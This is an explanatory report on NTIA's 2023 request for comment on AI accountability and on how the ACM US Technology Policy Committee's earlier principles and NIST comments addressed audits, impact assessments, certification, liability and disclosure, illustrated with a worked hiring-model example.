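# The ACM US Technology Policy Committee's comments to NTIA on AI accountability

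## NTIA's questions and the committee that answered them

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how the people who build and use artificial intelligence should be held accountable for what their systems do. NTIA was mainly interested in audits, assessments and certifications, which give outsiders evidence that a system is legal, safe and works as intended. The US Technology Policy Committee (USTPC) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computing researchers and practitioners, was among those who responded. ACM had already published principles for algorithmic systems that addressed much of the same subject matter.

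### What NTIA wanted, and what it could do

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register (2023) on 13 April. The request built on two earlier federal documents. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had issued a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, with five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or opportunities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released a voluntary risk management framework in January 2023. Both documents described what a trustworthy system should look like, but neither required companies to show that their own systems met that description. NTIA's request was about this missing step, which it called AI assurance.

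Some governments had already started to demand such demonstrations. NTIA pointed to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of very large online platforms, and to the EU's AI Act, then a draft, which would require a conformity assessment of certain high-risk tools before they were deployed. New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of some automated hiring tools. As early as 2011, the Federal Reserve had issued guidance that "objective, informed parties" should critically examine the models banks rely on.

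NTIA also saw that accountability could become a matter of paperwork. In its April notice, it asked how "supposed accountability measures might mask or minimize AI risks" and cited commentators who feared that a narrow audit would create false assurance. That caution fits a little awkwardly with a press release two months later, in which NTIA (2023) likened AI audits to the financial audits that create trust in a company's accounts. Financial auditors follow fairly uniform practices. In the April notice, NTIA had compared them with the people who check companies' environmental and social claims, whose standards vary widely. It predicted that AI accountability would also be a mixture, at least in the near term, and conceded that a consensus standard might be impossible to create for some features of trustworthy AI.

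NTIA had no power to turn the answers into rules. It is the President's principal adviser on telecommunications and information policy, and it promised to produce a report from the comments. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), a research centre at Utah State University, noted in its own comments that NTIA "cannot impose binding rules". A commenter who wanted mandatory audits therefore had to persuade NTIA, which then had to persuade somebody with the authority to require them. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), accordingly addresses its recommendations to other parts of the federal government.

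### The 34 questions

NTIA grouped its questions under six headings, and many of the questions have several parts. It told commenters they could skip questions or raise matters it had left out.

| NTIA's heading | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI accountability objectives | 1–8 | What audits, assessments and certifications are for, and whether they can backfire |
| Existing resources and models | 9–14 | Current practice, existing laws, and lessons from finance, privacy and cybersecurity |
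| Accountability subjects | 15–19 | Where in a system's supply chain and lifetime to look, and how to treat government's own systems |
| Accountability inputs and transparency | 20–23 | Record-keeping, access for outsiders, missing data, reporting of results |
| Barriers to effective accountability | 24–29 | Gaps in federal law, trade secrets, cost, the shortage of benchmarks |
| AI accountability policies | 30–34 | What government should require, fund or encourage |

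NTIA asked whether these mechanisms are valuable mostly because they win the trust of outsiders or because they change what happens inside a company. The answer affects their design, since a frank internal review that nobody else reads may improve engineering more than a published certificate would. NTIA also distinguished between audits that check a company's claims about its product, audits that check compliance with the law, and audits that check the product against nonbinding goals. It then asked whether any of this can have "meaningful impact" without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds. That is probably the hardest question on the list, because if the answer is no, voluntary auditing is largely a waste of effort.

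NTIA did not explicitly ask who should do the auditing, but several of its questions touched on it. It asked what internal and external reviews are each most useful for, who does this work now, and what hinders independent audits, including those that the company under examination does not welcome. Before the questions, NTIA listed proposals on which it particularly wanted views, including two that directly concern auditors: a definition of "independence" for third parties and a certification scheme for auditors.

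NTIA asked in more detail about access to data, including which records developers and deployers should keep (logs, versions, the reasons for selecting a model or a dataset) and for how long. It also asked what blocks the flow of information to outside examiners, whether trade secrets and nondisclosure agreements are obstacles, and which policies might ease access. Some checks for bias need sensitive data about the people they are meant to protect. NTIA acknowledged this trade-off with privacy but did not propose a way to resolve it.

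NTIA asked whether AI systems, especially riskier ones, should be released with quality assurance certifications. It separately asked how to scale accountability to risk and who should calculate that risk.

Liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm, is nearly absent from NTIA's 34 questions. The word occurs once, where NTIA gave "liability waivers" as an example of a practice that might make credible audits easier. NTIA also asked about the role of courts and what a federal AI law should contain, so commenters could discuss liability in those answers, but they had to raise it largely on their own initiative.

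Comments were due by 12 June 2023, and four days later NTIA put the total at roughly 1,447. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) attributes about 1,250 comments to private individuals and about 175 to organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity. Of the institutional comments, 48 percent came from industry, 37 percent from advocacy nonprofits, and 15 percent from academic and other research organisations. An NTIA employee read every comment.

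### One hiring model, four instruments

Assessment, independent audit, certification and liability are easy to confuse, and NTIA noted that official and academic writers use the first two terms without a standard definition. To see how the four differ, suppose a software vendor sells a model that scores job applications, and a hospital chain buys it to decide which applicants to interview.

Before the sale, the vendor's own staff look for ways the model might go wrong. They might compare men's and women's scores, or test whether a gap in employment lowers a score. This is an assessment, an examination of a system's risks or effects, often by the organisation that built or uses it. The vendor picks the questions and usually decides who reads the answers. The hospital chain could also assess the model on its own applicants.

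In an independent audit, someone who neither built nor deployed the model measures it against stated criteria. In hiring, one available criterion is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that enforcers of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 have long used. Title VII prohibits employment discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. To apply the rule, an auditor calculates the share of each group that gets through the selection and divides the lower share by the higher. A result under 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, though it does not settle whether anyone broke the law.

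Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the chain interviews only the highest scorers, who include 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The ratio is 0.07/0.10, or 0.7, and the model fails. In a busier year, the chain lowers its cut-off and interviews 600 men and 520 women. The ratio rises to about 0.87 and the model passes, although it hasn't changed. An auditor who examines only the vendor's product, without asking where the customer sets the cut-off, could miss the problem. This is one practical reason for NTIA's question about where in the supply chain accountability efforts should focus.

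The auditor's findings also depend on access. This ranges from what NTIA called a "black box" audit, in which the auditor gets no help from the company and might submit made-up applications to see how they score, to a "white box" audit, in which the company cooperates and opens its models and processes. NTIA's example of a cooperative audit was a 2021 paper by Christo Wilson and colleagues, which examined an automated tool for screening job applicants whose maker claimed that it satisfied the four-fifths rule. Even when a company cooperates, the data may not exist. If the vendor built the hospital chain's model to order, there are no past results to test. If other employers already use the model, the vendor may hold data that the chain lacks, or may have chosen not to collect any to protect privacy. NTIA described these hiring scenarios in question 22 and asked how accountability rules should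 deal with them.

Passing the four-fifths rule also does not show that the model is good at picking nurses, since a model that scored applicants at random would tend to pass. NTIA cited a 2022 audit by Alene Rhea and colleagues, which found that personality tests used in automated hiring could not be considered valid. NTIA suggested that the most useful audits should also consider whether using the technology made sense at all.

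NTIA noted that some audits are public while others go only to a regulator. A District of Columbia bill, for instance, would have required companies to share certain audits with the district's attorney general. Under that arrangement, a rejected applicant, who has the most at stake, might not see the audit.

Certification turns an examination into a formal statement that a system, organisation or auditor meets a standard. The vendor might show its certificate to the hospital chain, which would then not need to read a technical report. But a certificate for the model as the vendor tested it does not cover the chain's cut-off, and it becomes outdated if the vendor retrains the model.

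Liability, unlike any of this, can cost the vendor or the chain money if the model turns out to discriminate, because it gives the injured person a claim. A rejected applicant would most naturally bring that claim against the hospital chain, which made the decision. The chain might then blame the vendor. The vendor might reply that it trained the model on the chain's own hiring records and could not tell how the chain had collected them, or that it never intended the cut-off the chain chose. NTIA described this division of responsibility in general terms but offered no rule for dividing the liability. It did cite a 2017 article by the legal scholar Pauline Kim on the limits of Title VII liability as a means of preventing bias in automated hiring, so the agency knew that existing law might not be enough. It also asked who should pay for the audits themselves, which are a separate expense even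 when the model does not discriminate.

### The committee

USTPC is ACM's focal point for dealing with US government bodies and the public on all information technology policy except education and workforce issues, according to the committee's annual report for July 2023 to June 2024 (ACM, 2024). Its members are volunteers from industry, universities and government, and they numbered more than 170 in September 2023. Medsker (2023), in the newsletter column *AI Policy Matters*, described the committee as non-lobbying and "entirely apolitical", with the mission of helping policymakers understand computing well enough to make informed decisions. The committee's charter nonetheless includes taking positions, and it could hardly answer a question such as whether government should mandate audits without taking one.

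Subcommittees do most of the committee's work. The AI subcommittee watches for new technologies and research with policy implications, and its chair may write comments personally. As chair, Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, was lead author of the comments on federal AI research strategy (Matthews 2022). Under ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures* (2025), a subcommittee prepares a draft, the wider committee reviews it, and the committee's executive and ACM's management give final approval. Those procedures date from January 2025, well after NTIA's deadline. In the somewhat different arrangement that ACM described for 2023–24, a seven-person executive group and a larger secretariat of past chairs and subcommittee heads determined the committee's formal positions.

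Those positions belong to USTPC and not necessarily to ACM, whose members at large do not vote on what the committee files. The distinction is easy to miss because ACM's name is on the letterhead and, under the 2025 procedures at least, its management can refuse to approve a text. A USTPC comment represents the judgement of a group of specialists, and it would be inaccurate to quote it as the view of the computing profession.

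Jeremy Epstein, a deputy division director at the National Science Foundation, almost certainly chaired the committee in June 2023. An ACM roster from August 2021 lists him as chair, and ACM's *Preeminent US Technology Policy Organization Announces New Leadership*, dated 13 September 2023, says Larry Medsker was replacing him. The annual report lists Medsker as chair because it covers the year that began in July.

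Matthews led the AI subcommittee at the time. ACM records her as a co-chair from 2020 to 2022 and again from 2022 to 2025. Jonathan Smith co-chaired it with her in 2021, but it is unclear whether he still did in June 2023. Two Brown University computer scientists succeeded them, according to Brown CS's *Serena Booth And Suresh Venkatasubramanian Co-Chair ACM’s US Technology Policy Committee’s Subcommittee* (2025). Venkatasubramanian had co-written the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, part of the background to NTIA's request, while working at the White House.

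## The principles ACM had already published

ACM's policy committees published principles for algorithmic systems in 2017 and a longer set in 2022, before NTIA issued its questions in April 2023. Both times, the committees asked organisations to keep the records an auditor would need, but they said much less about whether audits should take place.

### The seven principles of 2017

The ACM US Public Policy Council (USACM), as USTPC was then called, published the principles in its *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a two-page document dated 12 January. USACM and its European counterpart re-released them together that May, according to *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI).

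The council was mainly worried about discrimination. Its examples, in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017), included job sites that might send more listings for well-paid work to men than to women. Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the council, cautioned that the principles could not guarantee unbiased results, but said they would keep professionals alert to bias and help limit the harm.

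The awareness principle is that everyone from a system's owners to its users should know that its design and use can introduce bias. The access and redress principle is that regulators should encourage ways for people to question a decision that has hurt them and obtain a remedy. The other five principles are accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing.

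Under USACM's accountability principle, institutions should be held responsible for decisions made by their algorithms, even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. The hospital chain in the earlier example could not excuse a biased shortlist by saying that the vendor's hiring model is inscrutable. USACM was less demanding about explanation and only "encouraged" institutions to explain both the general procedure and the specific decision, particularly in public policy. A rejected applicant might therefore know that the hospital chain was responsible but not find out why the model rejected them.

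Data provenance means a record of where the training data came from. USACM asked the builders of an algorithm to describe how they collected the data and to explore what biases the collection might have caused. It thought public scrutiny offered the best chance of correcting errors. But it accepted that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming the system could justify limiting access to "qualified and authorized individuals", though it did not say who would authorise them.

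USACM devoted one sentence to auditability, writing that models, algorithms, data and decisions "should be recorded so that they can be audited" when someone suspects harm. For the hospital chain, that would presumably mean keeping the version of the model it used, the applications, the scores, the cut-off and the list of people it interviewed. With those records, an outsider could recalculate the ratio of 0.7 that failed the four-fifths rule. But USACM didn't specify whether the vendor or the chain must keep the records, and it didn't require either to let anyone look at them.

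The principle on validation and testing comes closer to requiring an examination. Under it, institutions should validate their models rigorously, document the methods and results, and routinely test for discriminatory harm. However, this is an assessment rather than an independent audit, because the institution runs the tests on itself and USACM only encouraged it to publish the results.

Simson Garfinkel, Jeanna Matthews, Stuart Shapiro and Jonathan Smith explained the principles in Communications of the ACM that September. By auditability they meant logging and record keeping, for instance to settle a dispute or satisfy a regulator. They acknowledged that more research was needed on how to log automated decisions for this purpose. For testing, they suggested techniques such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. They were open to industry self-regulation,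 but in their experience it works only when there is already a consensus on standards. If policymakers preferred to regulate, they thought the principles could serve as a starting point, as the Code of Fair Information Practices had for privacy law.

At the time, auditors had little to work with. Garfinkel wrote in American Scientist (2017) that neither the public nor regulators had a right to inspect proprietary algorithms or their training data, even when the algorithms served public purposes. At a panel Garfinkel moderated, the forensic investigator Geoff Cohen said inspections did happen, typically when someone was suing a company or thinking of buying it. A startup called Legal Robot was using the principles as the framework for its transparency report, but the company was reporting on itself.

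### Vendors who resisted review

Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, listed ways deployed systems fell short of the 2017 principles. Some vendors' terms of service prohibited publishing benchmark results without permission. Vendors had also used computer-crime and copyright laws against researchers who allegedly exposed defects.

In two of Matthews's cases, the people affected by a program or formula at first had no way to have it examined. In New York City, defence experts went for years without access to the source code of FST, a program that matches DNA evidence to suspects. An expert who finally reviewed the code found quality problems and undisclosed methods that discarded data that might have helped the defence. In Idaho, people who asked why their benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, had dropped were at first told that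 the formula was a trade secret. Forced disclosures later revealed incorrect input data and fundamental statistical flaws in the formula.

Matthews also doubted that companies' own tests would fill this gap. A vendor may test mainly to document that its product works, and the buyer may not share the interests of the people it is used to judge. Matthews urged developers to encourage external testing and to provide interfaces that let outsiders test a system automatically.

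### The nine principles of 2022

Some of those complaints appeared in ACM's next set of principles, the *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), because Matthews was one of its two lead authors. The other was Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist then at Northeastern University. They wrote it for ACM's US and European committees jointly.

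The committees covered algorithmic systems in general, including those that do not use AI. Baeza-Yates (2023) later gave a reason for this breadth when criticising the draft EU AI Act in *An Introduction to Responsible AI*. He argued that automated decision tools are common in recruitment and finance, and that a law confined to AI would leave an easy loophole for those that do not use it.

The table matches each of the nine principles with the 2017 principles whose content it most nearly continues.

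| 2022 principle | Main request | Nearest in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy and competency | Have authority, expertise and a scientific basis before building | None |
| Minimizing harm | Assess impacts routinely and reduce harm | Awareness; validation and testing |
| Security and privacy | Follow good practice throughout the system's life | None |
| Transparency | Document data and models; help outsiders test | Data provenance; validation and testing |
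| Interpretability and explainability | Explain procedures and individual decisions | Explanation |
| Maintainability | Keep evidence of soundness, including a log of errors | Validation and testing |
| Contestability and auditability | Let people challenge decisions; keep records for audit | Access and redress; auditability |
| Accountability and responsibility | Answer for the whole system as deployed | Accountability |
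| Limiting environmental impacts | Report and restrain carbon emissions | None |

The match is not exact. *Responsible AI & AI Governance* (Baeza-Yates, 2026) paired validation and testing only with maintainability, although the routine check for discriminatory harm moved to the principle on minimising harm. Transparency was added to correct an omission. It was in the title of the 2017 statement but not on the list of principles, as Baeza-Yates pointed out in *Ten Key Questions that a Company Should Ask to have Responsible AI*, a PyCon DE talk.

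Under the transparency principle, the committees encouraged developers to document how they chose their datasets, variables and models, how they assured quality, and how they looked for bias. Each output should come with a confidence level, so that a person can step in when it is low. Developers should also make third-party testing easier, for example by opening a programming interface to testers and dropping terms of service that discourage publication. For systems with a critical impact on life and well-being, the committees wrote that independent verification and validation "should be required".

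The committees distinguish interpretability, which concerns the procedures an algorithm follows, from explainability, which concerns the specific decisions it makes. A vendor provides interpretability by describing how its model weighs experience and qualifications, and explainability by telling a nurse why the model gave one application a low score. The committees still only encouraged both, but they added that explainability may be as important as accuracy. They also warned against after-the-fact rationalisations that do not reflect how the decision was made. Such rationalisations can hide the real cause of a low score from an auditor.

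The principle on contestability and auditability made managers responsible for keeping records, which must now be good enough for someone to replicate the results. The records should be available when harm is "suspected or alleged", where USACM had written only "suspected". The addition could matter to a rejected applicant, who can allege harm even if the hospital chain suspects none. The committees also wanted organisations to publish their auditing strategies so that researchers and public interest groups could suggest improvements. As in 2017, the principles called on regulators to encourage ways for people to question outcomes and seek redress.

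Under the principle of accountability and responsibility, an organisation is responsible for the entire system as deployed in its own setting. The hospital chain would be responsible for its cut-off as well as the model it bought. If the chain finds a problem, it should document how it will fix the problem and when it would suspend or abandon the system.

The committees also narrowed the exception for secrecy. Trade secrets, privacy and the risk of people gaming the system can still justify limiting access to qualified people only, but they cannot justify limiting third-party scrutiny or excuse a developer from fixing errors. The vendors in Matthews's cases probably could not have met that standard.

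The committees deliberately used "responsible" in the title rather than "trustworthy", the term around which NTIA framed its request. They objected to asking users to trust systems without sufficient evidence, and put the burden of producing that evidence on designers and developers. Baeza-Yates compared "trustworthy AI" to "trustworthy aviation", a phrase that would have worried anyone buying an aeroplane ticket a century ago.

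### Matching duties to impact

The committees recommended "impact tiers", with stricter transparency requirements for systems that could endanger life or that operate in regulated areas such as hiring, housing and credit. ACM (2022), in announcing the principles, dismissed a "one size fits all" approach as ineffective. The committees also recommended that maintenance be proportionate to impact. The hospital chain's hiring model would clearly belong in a high tier, but it is much less clear whether it has the critical impact on life and well-being that calls for independent verification.

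The committees did not say how many tiers there should be or who should assign systems to them, and their lead authors seem to have favoured different approaches. Baeza-Yates criticised the four risk categories in the draft EU AI Act, arguing that risk is continuous and that companies classifying their own systems may have a conflict of interest. He preferred phased approval, modelled on US regulation of medicines. In BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023), Matthews drew favourable parallels with the European hierarchy and wanted regulators to concentrate on the systems with the most severe and most probable consequences. These views are compatible only if someone other than the deployer decides which systems belong in that group.

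An organisation applying the principles would begin with a governance process for deciding whether to build or deploy a system at all. The professionals in charge would then consult the people affected and settle trade-offs using professional knowledge of the field. For example, a health system might tolerate more false alarms to avoid missing an illness, while a criminal court should worry more about imprisoning an innocent person.

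The committees added four recommendations. Builders and operators should hold systems to the same standards as humans who make equivalent decisions. Developers should carry out extensive impact assessments before deployment. Policymakers should mandate audit trails. Operators should be responsible for their decisions whether or not they use an algorithm.

Baeza-Yates and Matthews did not expect market forces to bring this about where a company's interests differ from the public's. They wanted public policy "to require, or at least encourage" impact assessments, as well as systems that people can explain and audit. An agency deciding whether to recommend mandatory audits is mainly choosing between requiring them and encouraging them.

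### Auditable or audited

In 2022, the committees called for mandatory audit trails, meaning logs from which someone could reconstruct what a system did. A company could comply by logging every decision, without being audited. The committees did not propose a general duty to undergo an outside audit in either 2017 or 2022.

Independent verification of critical systems comes closest to an exception. In engineering, verification and validation mean checking that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. This work overlaps heavily with an audit. But the committees did not define "independent", so a separate team inside the vendor's company might qualify. NTIA had asked for views on how to define the term.

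There is a reasonable case for starting with records. Nobody can audit a past decision if the data are gone, and a logging rule can take effect before there are enough competent auditors. It probably also costs less than regular outside audits. But keeping records will make a company more careful only if it expects someone to read them. FST's source code, for example, didn't help the defence until an expert could examine it.

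The committees left most practical arrangements open. They did not say what would qualify an auditor or who should appoint one. University centres were one possible source, since Baeza-Yates's institute at Northeastern offered technical audits of AI systems, but the principles do not mention them. The committees acknowledged that transparency can be too expensive but did not say who should pay for it. They also set no retention period or numerical test, so an auditor of the hiring model would have to borrow the four-fifths rule from employment law.

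A failed audit has no fixed consequence. The organisation that deployed the system writes its own plan for repairing it and sets the conditions for suspending it. On compensation, Baeza-Yates and Matthews wrote that liability "must be determined by law and public policy".

### The generative AI principles of June 2023

The two committees' joint principles on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code and other content) are dated 27 June 2023. This was 15 days after NTIA's deadline, so a comment filed on time could not have cited the published version. ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023) reproduces the introduction, in which the committees warned that existing ways of avoiding harm "likely will not suffice". The committees reaffirmed five of the nine principles from 2022, adapted the other four, and added four new ones.

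The new principle on limits to deployment is stricter than most of the 2022 text. A high-risk system should operate only if it has adequate safeguards, including a "human in the loop", and there is a clear consensus among those concerned that its benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Providers should assess the risks and consider a hierarchy of risk levels from unacceptable to minimal, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*. The human in the loop may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Matthews, a co-author of the new principles, argued in 2019 that people might do more good investigating reported errors than rubber-stamping every decision.

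Personal data control addresses the use of people's information in ways they did not expect. Matthews compared such use to hiring a cleaner, who needs access to your home, and discovering that the cleaner has been photographing everything in it. Correctability concerns correcting a system's errors. This is a pressing need for language models, which, Matthews told BigDATAwire, make things up.

The ownership principle deals with rights over generated material, but responsibility for that material is also uncertain. Ravi Jain, another co-author, asked whether liability should fall on the provider of the base model, the provider of the service built on it, or the creator of the content the output derives from. Jain said the answer was unclear and that law and policy needed to settle it quickly.

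## The committee's position on audits, certification, liability and transparency

Searches by title, docket number and author have not found USTPC's response to NTIA, so its recommendations, length and authors remain unknown. The committee's letters to other agencies show what it thought about audits, assessments and disclosure in the two years before NTIA's deadline, but they can't establish what it told NTIA. The most detailed letter went to NIST, which was then drafting the voluntary risk management framework that NTIA later built on.

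ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Document Archive* lists earlier comments from the committee to NTIA on big data and consumer privacy in August 2014, and on the internet of things (everyday devices connected to a network) in June 2016 and March 2017. In the March 2017 comments, sent two months after it published its seven principles, the committee urged the Commerce Department to address algorithmic capabilities, privacy and security more fully.

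### Three rounds of comments to NIST

The committee's first letter to NIST, *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (19 August 2021), is one page long. In it, the committee recommended ACM's Code of Ethics, revised in 2018, and attached the 2017 statement. The committee added nothing new on audits.

The committee also wrote that it "fully agrees" with NIST's framing of the task, which was largely about making AI trustworthy so that the public would have confidence in it. The ACM US Technology Policy Committee (2022) later objected to the claim, in NIST's draft framework of 17 March 2022, that risk falls as trustworthiness rises. It called this claim "too reductionist" because it ignored the difference between what people perceive and what they can measure. For example, every manager at the hospital chain might trust the hiring model while it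 scored women unfairly. The same objection led ACM's committees to prefer the word "responsible" that October.

Between the two letters, in December 2021, seven people commented on NIST's concept paper for the framework in *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper* (Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues, 2021). They wrote as individuals, although six belonged to USTPC. Two of the six, Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Jeanna Matthews, were later principal authors of the committee's 2022 comments, along with its former chair Stuart Shapiro. The 2022 comments reused much of the text, so the differences give some idea of what changed when personal opinions became a committee position.

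The committee softened some of the language. The seven individuals had written that government action "is needed" to establish standards, whereas the committee wrote that it "may be necessary". The individuals wanted "requirements" for engaging affected communities, whereas the committee suggested that involving them could be beneficial. According to the ACM US Technology Policy Committee's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2024), the committee seeks consensus positions that reflect the diverse interests of ACM's members, which could explain the caution. But the committee went further than the individuals in adding that government might have to enforce the standards as well as set them, and in asking for independent checks on the riskiest systems.

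Matthews's publications list at Clarkson University includes a letter dated 26 April 2022 from IEEE-USA, an engineers' organisation, on the same NIST draft. The university later described her as part of the NIST team developing the framework. Her involvement probably helped the committee write comments that NIST could use. It also means that the committee's letter and IEEE-USA's were not entirely independent.

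### Audits before and after someone suspects harm

In 2022, the committee mainly asked NIST to rank risks and match precautions to them. Risks to human life would presumably go in the top tier. Hiring, credit, housing and the allocation of public resources might go in the second. The committee had named the same four areas as high-impact or highly regulated that March, when Matthews and colleagues advised the White House on AI research. The number of people affected would matter too, so a system with a million users would need more safeguards than one with a thousand.

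NIST would then help organisations work out a system's "integrity level", roughly how dependable it has to be, and recommend specific activities for each level. The committee listed six processes that organisations should develop. The table applies them to the hospital chain's hiring model.

| Process the committee recommended | What it could involve for the hiring model |
|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the scores follow the specification and help to identify good nurses |
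| Support for audits where someone suspects harm | Keeping the applications, scores and cut-offs from each hiring round |
| Data provenance | Recording which past hiring decisions the vendor used for training |
| Questioning and redress | Giving a rejected applicant a way to challenge the score |
| Independent verification and validation, in the highest risk tiers | Having someone independent carry out the first check |
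| A decision on whether to build the system | Asking whether a model should score nurses at all |

The committee wanted the independent check for all systems in the highest "tiers". The plural suggests that this includes the second tier, and the committee gave hiring as an example of a second-tier use, so the hospital chain's model would probably qualify. The October 2022 principles seem narrower because they call for independent verification only of critical systems. But they would make it mandatory, which is more than the committee could ask of NIST, an agency without regulatory authority.

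If an audit begins only when someone suspects harm, a harmful model may never be audited. A rejected applicant doesn't see the interview rates for men and women, and without them she has little reason to suspect the model. The people who could compare those rates work for the chain or the vendor, and neither gains much from reporting a problem. Independent verification avoids this because it doesn't require anyone to complain first.

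Baeza-Yates and colleagues had suggested another solution in December 2021, when they asked NIST to consider ways of both "incentivizing and enabling" outside testing of deployed systems, especially tests for errors that affect particular people or groups. For instance, a tester could submit pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. The committee left this idea out of its 2022 comments to NIST, but the principles issued that October included a version of it, a request that developers make third-party testing easier. An independent verifier can examine a model before anyone relies on it, while outside testers can find errors that appear later, perhaps after the vendor retrains it.

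The individuals also asked NIST to deal with what they called diffused responsibility. Developers often reuse datasets and models built for other purposes, so they suggested that NIST explicitly address the validation of acquired components and encourage metadata that makes validation easier. This bears on NTIA's later question about where in the supply chain to look. If the vendor had adapted a model designed to rank sales staff, it would have to show that the model also worked for nurses. In 2022, the committee made a related point to NIST, that designers and developers may not control all of a system's technical characteristics. The hospital chain's cut-off is an example of such a characteristic.

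None of the comments to NIST define "independent" or address who is qualified to audit or who should pay. The individuals did propose documentation standards, which would be useful to an auditor. These would cover how representative a dataset is, how much risk the people consulted were willing to accept, and the grounds for linking a feature of the data to an output. For the hiring model, the last of these would require the vendor to justify treating an employment gap as a sign of a worse nurse.

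### What a measurement can miss

The committee reminded NIST that when a system is running, both the model and the methods for managing its risks are uncertain. The four-fifths rule shows why uncertainty in the methods matters. Suppose only 100 men and 100 women apply to the hospital chain, and it interviews ten of the men and seven of the women. The ratio is 0.7, as in the larger example, so the model fails the test again. But even if the model treated men and women identically, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same interview rates, chance would produce such a gap only about one time in 50. An auditor who reports the ratio without the number of applicants therefore omits information needed to judge how reliable the ratio is.

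Some harms are even harder to measure. Baeza-Yates and colleagues gave the example of a media recommendation system that polarises a person's beliefs over several years. Each recommendation has very little effect, so an auditor checking individual outputs might find nothing wrong. They asked NIST for guidance on what to do when the timescale or uncertainty makes measurement infeasible, and when people with different values disagree about how serious a risk is.

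Even so, the committee noted in an annotation to the draft that thinking about risks in a structured way can help "even in the absence of defined thresholds". NTIA later asked whether accountability measures can have much effect without enforceable thresholds. The committee's remark concerns organisations that want to understand their own risks, but it is much less persuasive for companies that would rather not know, and NTIA had to consider both.

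### Assessments that can end in a refusal

The committee "especially" recommended algorithmic impact assessments. It distinguished them from risk assessments, which tend to focus on managing risks as the developer or deployer sees them. For the hospital chain, a risk assessment might cover lawsuits, bad publicity and unfilled posts. An impact assessment would give more weight to nurses who lose a chance of work, and to patients if the model prefers the wrong candidates. The committee suggested involving people the system might harm, from its design through its maintenance.

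The committee also wanted these evaluations to be able to stop a project. Four of its 20 annotations to NIST's draft concern this. It complained that one passage seemed to require an organisation to develop and assess a system before deciding not to develop it. Another treated the system as a "fait accompli", and the committee thought the phrase about benefits outweighing risks assumed something that should have been a finding. A third passage treated appropriateness as a purely technical question, but the committee thought a society's values could rule out some uses from the outset, leaving no risk to manage.

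This is a demanding standard for a company's self-assessment. The hospital chain can still refuse to buy the hiring model after the vendor has paid to build it, but the vendor's own staff would have had to object much earlier. The committee seems to have recognised part of the difficulty, since it warned NIST that existing company-wide risk management processes might not be designed for ethical questions and might have to change.

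### Disclosure, tier by tier

On transparency, the committee suggested to NIST that a deployer argue, publicly or to some other audience (the committee did not specify which), that its system belongs in a particular tier. The deployer would then disclose which of the recommended conditions for that tier it had met and which it had not. The hospital chain, for example, might report that it uses a second-tier system, keeps records of its data and has an appeals process, but has not obtained independent verification.

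These disclosures are attractive because they need no regulator. A nurses' union or a journalist could use them to compare hospital chains, and a chain that had skipped the independent check would at least have to admit it. But under a voluntary framework, a chain with an embarrassing list can decline to publish it, and the committee did not propose that anyone verify the disclosures.

Letting deployers argue for their own tier creates a further problem, because each has little reason to mention how many others use the same model. The hospital chain could point out that it has only 2,000 applicants, but if 500 other employers of the same size use the vendor's model, the model scores a million people. The individuals' version in December 2021 referred to an "assigned" integrity level, which suggests that someone else would assign it. Baeza-Yates, who helped write both versions, later objected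 to self-classification in the draft EU AI Act.

The committee also asked NIST to widen its draft definition of AI, which covered only processes that learn from data. It argued that opaque automated decisions carry similar risks whether or not the system learns. Under the draft definition, if a hospital chain replaced its hiring model with a fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone who had been out of work for a year, the framework would not have applied to the rule, even if it excluded more women than the model did.

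### Why leave less to the market

The committee gave NIST an economic argument for standards. Organisations often buy automated systems to make decisions faster and more cheaply. Protecting the people affected by those decisions costs money and slows things down, so market forces "may often be insufficient". The committee compared AI with food and medicines, whose risks are hard for consumers to inspect. If anything, the comparison understates the problem in hiring, because job applicants cannot choose which model screens their applications, while shoppers who distrust a brand can usually buy another.

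Baeza-Yates and colleagues had concluded more directly that a voluntary framework might not be enough to create trust in AI. NIST nevertheless kept its framework voluntary. In the NTIA report, Goodman quotes a US–EU roadmap that describes the framework as "not a compliance mechanism" and as a way for organisations and society to determine their acceptable levels of risk. This approach is very different from setting fixed tiers with a list of expected activities for each.

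Neither the committee nor the individuals discussed certification or liability in their comments to NIST. The closest they came to liability was proposing redress for people harmed by an algorithm's decision, and the individuals wanted NIST to require deployers to set up procedures for it. Under such a procedure, a human recruiter could reconsider a nurse's rejected application, but she would not necessarily receive compensation.

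### Filings after NTIA's deadline

USTPC kept writing to the government about AI after June 2023. Its annual report for the year beginning July 2023 lists 11 policy documents, six of which have AI in their titles. They include comments to the Food and Drug Administration on AI in drug development, to the Copyright Office, and to the State and Commerce Departments on the G7's principles for AI. The annual report gives only titles and dates, so it does not show whether the committee changed its position on audits.

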